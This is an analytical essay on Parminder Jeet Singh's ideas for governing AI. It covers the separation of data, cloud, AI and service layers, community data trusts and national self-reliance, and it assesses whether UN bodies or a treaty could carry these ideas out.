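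In Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution*, a summary of another session at the India summit, Bella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British think tank, calls universal agreement on AI a "no-go" in the current geopolitical climate. She suggests starting with coalitions on single issues, which could later grow through multilateral formats. This is probably the most practical way to get any rules soon, but it also means that a few states write the text and the rest decide whether to sign, which was Singh's objection to the OECD. Admitting more members reduces this problem only slowly. When the Global Partnership on AI merged with the OECD, the combined group had 44 countries, only six of them from outside the OECD, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion*.

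## Binding rules for AI and what the UN had built by 2026

Singh is more interested in who owns AI systems than in what they might do wrong, which is the subject of most proposals for AI rules. In *Breaking up Big Tech*, Singh (2020) complained that AI governance was still in a "harm prevention" phase, concerned with bias and explainability, and that even the dominant companies seemed keen on such rules. He wanted governments to address who gets the economic gains from AI and who controls the data behind it.

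### Splitting up the layers

In Singh's account, a digital company builds power in a loop. It attracts users with a cheap or free service, collects the data they generate, and processes it in the cloud to produce what he calls "digital intelligence", meaning trained AI that can help run a whole industry. The company uses this to coordinate and eventually control the people who work in the industry, which brings in more data. He thought this concentrated power even more than network effects do (a service becomes more useful as more people join). He reasoned that a combined dataset reveals more than the same data in separate pieces, and that one "brain" coordinates a system better than two.

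He therefore wanted regulators to be able to separate four layers of the business: collecting data, running the cloud, developing AI, and using AI to serve the public. He had little faith in fines and orders to behave better, because digital companies change quickly, regulators can't see inside their systems, and customers soon become too dependent to leave. He presented full separation as an ideal but would let regulators choose a milder measure for a particular industry.

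Singh's clearest example was driving. Google could develop AI for driving and would have to offer it to carmakers and taxi fleets without discrimination, but could not enter those businesses itself. Uber could develop AI for its own rides, but could not become a specialist AI supplier to its rivals.

Farm advice is a second example. GRAIN, an organisation that supports small farmers, reports that Microsoft gives Indian start-ups free use of its farm-data cloud. The start-ups build apps for things like crop advice, and in return they generate more detailed data for Microsoft. GRAIN argues that these firms are building blocks for Microsoft's cloud and not its competitors, even though the market for apps looks competitive. India had 450 agricultural technology start-ups in 2019 and 6,224 in 2023.

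Singh did not work through a farming case himself. His rules would apply roughly like this:

| Layer | Microsoft and the start-ups, as GRAIN describes them | Under full separation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Start-ups feed farm data into Microsoft's cloud | An independent trust holds the data and controls who uses it |
| Cloud | Microsoft stores the data | Microsoft can rent out storage and computing, but cannot exploit the data |
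| AI | Microsoft turns the data into products to sell | A separate developer trains crop models and offers them to every app on equal terms |
| Service | Start-ups advise farmers | Start-ups still advise farmers, but with a choice of suppliers |

The rules would be harder on Bayer, which sells seeds and pesticides and also runs the farm-data platform FieldView. In *Commons to Code*, Rosado and Vogliano trace FieldView's data from the farm through storage and processing to the point where it makes money, and find corporate infrastructure and contracts at every stage. Under full separation, Bayer would have to choose between selling to farmers and developing AI for the whole sector.

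Singh admitted that separation might leave society with somewhat less powerful AI, but he thought the loss worth accepting. He also worried that a stand-alone AI developer could still become a monopoly. If it did, he suggested, the businesses that use the AI could jointly own the AI, or the state could provide it as a public utility.

His diagnosis has some recent support. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, concludes that existing competition approaches are of limited use against data monopolies in AI, partly because regulators who look at one market at a time miss the harm. This is a reason to try another approach, but it isn't evidence that separation would work.

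The bigger problem is that Singh designed the scheme for AI that learns from one industry's data and serves that industry. The leading companies now sell general-purpose assistants directly to the public, and a farmer can show an assistant a photo of a diseased leaf. It is unclear whether the company is then developing AI or running a farm-advice service. If answering the farmer counts as running a service, the rule would stop developers from offering assistants to the public at all, but if it doesn't, the rule would not apply to the largest AI companies. Singh discussed OpenAI's goal of general AI in 2020, but he called the feasibility of this all-encompassing approach "suspect" and did not work out how to regulate it.

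He meant the scheme mainly for national law. Each country would pass new legislation and create a separate regulator for the digital economy. He addresses the international side in one sentence, in a passage on cloud platforms, saying that a "concerted and holistic national and international approach is required".

### Who would own the data

A trust that holds farm data must hold it for someone, and Singh argued in *Data and Digital Intelligence Commons* that much of the world's data belongs to the communities it describes. This put him at odds with many of his allies, since he complained that civil society activists often fall for the idea that data is an open resource anyone may take.

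Singh and Gurumurthy (2020), in *Data Sharing Requires a Data Commons Framework Law*, outlined an Indian statute called the "National and Community Data (Protection and Sharing) Act". It would cover pooled data that identifies nobody, such as crop yields across a district. A company would keep the data it produces internally, but data about a community would belong to that community. A trustee, often the nearest unit of government, would exercise the community's rights.

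A new National Data Trust would decide which data companies had to share and whether they could charge for it. Some data would be free, some would be sold at a fair and non-discriminatory price, and some would be traded in regulated markets. Existing practices would stay legal until the authorities wrote rules for a particular sector or type of data. This too was a national proposal, and one of its stated purposes was to grow India's digital industry.

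Singh and Gurumurthy (2022) made the best argument for collective ownership in a later text, *A Primer on Data and Economic Justice*. They observed that European law already lets individuals move their data between companies, but that hardly anyone does, and they explained this as a prisoner's dilemma. One trader's data is worth almost nothing to a platform, so moving it achieves little, but the data of all the traders together is the platform's most valuable asset. If the traders could withdraw it as a group, they could bargain with the platform much as a trade union bargains with an employer. So could the "farmers of a rural district", one of the communities they mention.

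But a farmer who distrusts Bayer may not trust the district administration either, particularly if it also sets her water charges. Singh and Gurumurthy conceded in the primer that the danger of authoritarian states built on data is "absolutely real". They also found that an Indian expert committee on which Singh had sat had proposed community trusts for data without properly working out how communities would govern them. Until somebody works that out, community ownership could easily turn into state ownership.

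### Self-reliance and common rules

In April 2023 Singh and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the Indian software think tank iSPIRT, wrote an article about AI and national independence in the Hindustan Times. IT for Change reprinted it as *An ‘Atmanirbhar’ AI Will Benefit India. Here’s Why* (“atmanirbhar” means self-reliant). The article is about India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, which wanted AI to help it supervise the financial system. The bank had shortlisted seven foreign companies, one of which would build the AI system and probably run it.

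Singh and Sharma feared that the winner would see sensitive financial data continuously. Contracts usually stop a supplier from taking personal data away, but anonymised data still reveals patterns that a foreign competitor could exploit or a hostile state could use as a weapon. They wanted the bank to keep control in-house, split the work among several consultants and rely on Indian skills, but they did not ask for any international rule.

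It is doubtful how far India can go on its own. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms* (2024) describes self-reliance across AI supply chains as "challenging" for India. *Sovereign AI* (2025), by Shalabh Kumar Singh (not Parminder Jeet Singh) and Sengupta, points out that AI depends on data pipelines, chip supply chains and open-source software that cross borders. But the Reserve Bank proposal is more modest than full self-reliance, since a central bank can keep control of its supervisory software without making its own chips.

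Global rules could help with this kind of independence. An Indian law on farm data is difficult to enforce if the data is on a server abroad. In the 2022 primer, Singh and Gurumurthy wrote that a country can require companies to keep its data at home, or governments can make "appropriate international agreements" that guarantee each country's right to govern its data wherever it travels. They wanted these agreements to protect economic and social rights as well as privacy and security. They also suggested exploring whether the place where data originates should have primary jurisdiction over it.

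Singh seems to have come closest to proposing a binding global instrument for AI in a few paragraphs of a primer about data, which include no draft treaty or means of enforcement. The primer was published through the Global Partnership on AI, a club arrangement. The framework convention he recommended in 2016 was for digital issues in general.

Self-reliance and common rules start to conflict when every country follows the same advice. Singh and Sharma wrote that some foreign central banks hire Indian companies for this kind of software, which they took as proof of Indian skill. By the article's reasoning, those banks should worry about their data too. The primer gives a similar example, the EU's GAIA-X project, which Singh and Gurumurthy largely admire. The project builds shared cloud and data systems, but only companies headquartered in the EU can take part in governing them, which excludes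 Indian companies as well as Google.

A treaty could settle this by setting what a country may demand of foreign suppliers and what it must allow them. India would have to accept limits on its freedom to favour Indian firms. Smaller countries would probably gain more, because many of them could not build their own AI industry under any policy.

### What the UN has set up

The UN's new bodies deal with very little of this. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for two bodies that governments had promised in the Global Digital Compact. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They report annually on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, but may not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and other stakeholders discuss policy. It first took place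 in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

The Inter-Parliamentary Union's briefing for members of parliament, *Global governance of AI*, describes the mandate of both bodies as "primarily consultative", with no authority to set binding rules for governments or the AI industry.

In 2016 Singh had several tasks in mind for a UN agency, and the Panel takes on only part of one of them, research. The Dialogue is closer to the Internet Governance Forum, which he had refused to accept as a substitute for policy-making by governments.

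Some people expect more from the two bodies. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed a roadmap to give the meetings priorities and a sequence. That would organise them better without giving them more power. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Cheney (2026), in *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector*, that efforts like the Panel could help shift power and opportunity toward the global South. The Panel may well help a government that has few AI experts of its own, but knowing more about Microsoft's farm cloud doesn't give that government any rights over the data in it.

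In September 2026 Singapore called for a framework convention, which is much closer to what Singh had asked for ten years earlier. The call created no institution, budget or obligation, and even a finished convention would bind only the states that joined it. A framework convention would suit Singh's aims if governments later added a protocol on data ownership, but they could also agree only on safety rules.

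### Where the large states stand

India still wants a global agreement, but its priorities have moved away from Singh's. In November 2025 Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI. According to Business Standard's *An AI Compact* (2025), he emphasised oversight, transparency, building in safety from the start, and bans on deepfakes and criminal misuse. Those are rules for preventing harm, and a compact need not be binding. In 2011, by contrast, India proposed a permanent UN committee with detailed powers.

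The United States has openly opposed UN governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the Scientific Panel's members.

China supports a central role for the UN, but it has also proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai, which could compete with the UN for members and attention. In July 2025, India and China signed a declaration on AI by the BRICS group of emerging economies that endorsed UN-led governance. This gives many developing countries some backing from large states. But endorsing the UN in a declaration commits these governments to little, and none of them has to open its companies' data as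 a result.

### Would a treaty be too slow, or empty?

In 2020 Singh wrote that dependence on a dominant company's AI becomes nearly irreversible, and that regulators must therefore act early. By that reasoning, a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate and ratify would come too late to prevent the damage he predicted.

Negotiators would also need to agree on what the treaty covers. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024), a study of the prospects for a framework convention, uses "advanced AI" for both general-purpose models and exceptional specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. That boundary is based on capability, but Singh would need a different one, because a fairly simple crop model could matter a great deal to him if one company had trained it on data from every farm in a country.

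Technical standards are a quicker option. Bilel Jamoussi, a senior official at the ITU, argued in Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* that they are the most practical way to start cooperating, since governments have struggled to agree on governance. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large models that other AI products run on. A buyer can use a benchmark to judge how well a model performs, but benchmarks don't affect who owns the model or the data.

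The other fast methods have not produced much binding law either. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* lists four years of summits and declarations by groups of states, and compares governments to the Red Queen, running just to stay in place. So a slow treaty is not necessarily worse than the alternatives, provided countries pass their own laws in the meantime, which Singh's 2020 proposals would allow.

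Governments might also agree on a treaty that requires very little of them. The Council of Europe's AI convention is binding, but Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, notes that it exempts AI for national security and contains a get-out clause. He thinks similar UN efforts could struggle or even fail. A security exemption like this would barely weaken a rule about crop data, but it could easily nullify one about financial data, because Singh and Sharma themselves presented the Reserve Bank's data as a security matter.

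Ullah and Sohail (2025), in *Regulating AI Across Borders*, try to avoid an empty treaty by giving states different levels of obligation and putting the details for each sector in an annex. Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that a single global agency could not cope with the variety of problems AI causes and that the UN should update its existing institutions. Ullah and Sohail's design partly answers him, because agriculture officials could write the farming annex, and the common part of the treaty could cover the shared questions that had led Singh to prefer one agency.

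The hardest objection to answer is that the states where the leading companies are based may refuse to join a treaty. According to the House of Lords Library, three American companies had almost two thirds of the global cloud market in 2025, and the only non-American companies among the top eight were Chinese. A treaty without the United States and China would leave out the home governments of all eight.

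One reply is that the other countries are these companies' customers. *A New Convention for Data and Cyberspace*, an IT for Change essay proposing a treaty on internet governance, argues that the rest of the world, if it unites, can force the holdouts into "a reasonable agreement". The EU's Digital Markets Act offers some evidence for this. It requires dominant platforms to give the traders and drivers who use them access to their own data, and it applies to American companies without any treaty with the United States. A company might leave a small country that adopted such a rule alone, but leaving would cost it much more if fifty countries adopted the rule together.

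However, governments may not unite. AI Now Institute's *Analyzing India's AI Industrial Policy* reports that India has wanted to encourage big cloud companies to build more data centres there. A government competing for a company's investment will be reluctant to threaten to exclude it.

The reply also works better for some of Singh's proposals than for others. Without American or Chinese consent, countries that use AI could require companies to share local farm data as a condition of doing business. They could also stop an AI developer from running a farm-advice service on their territory. But they would need the United States to make Microsoft separate its cloud and AI businesses worldwide.
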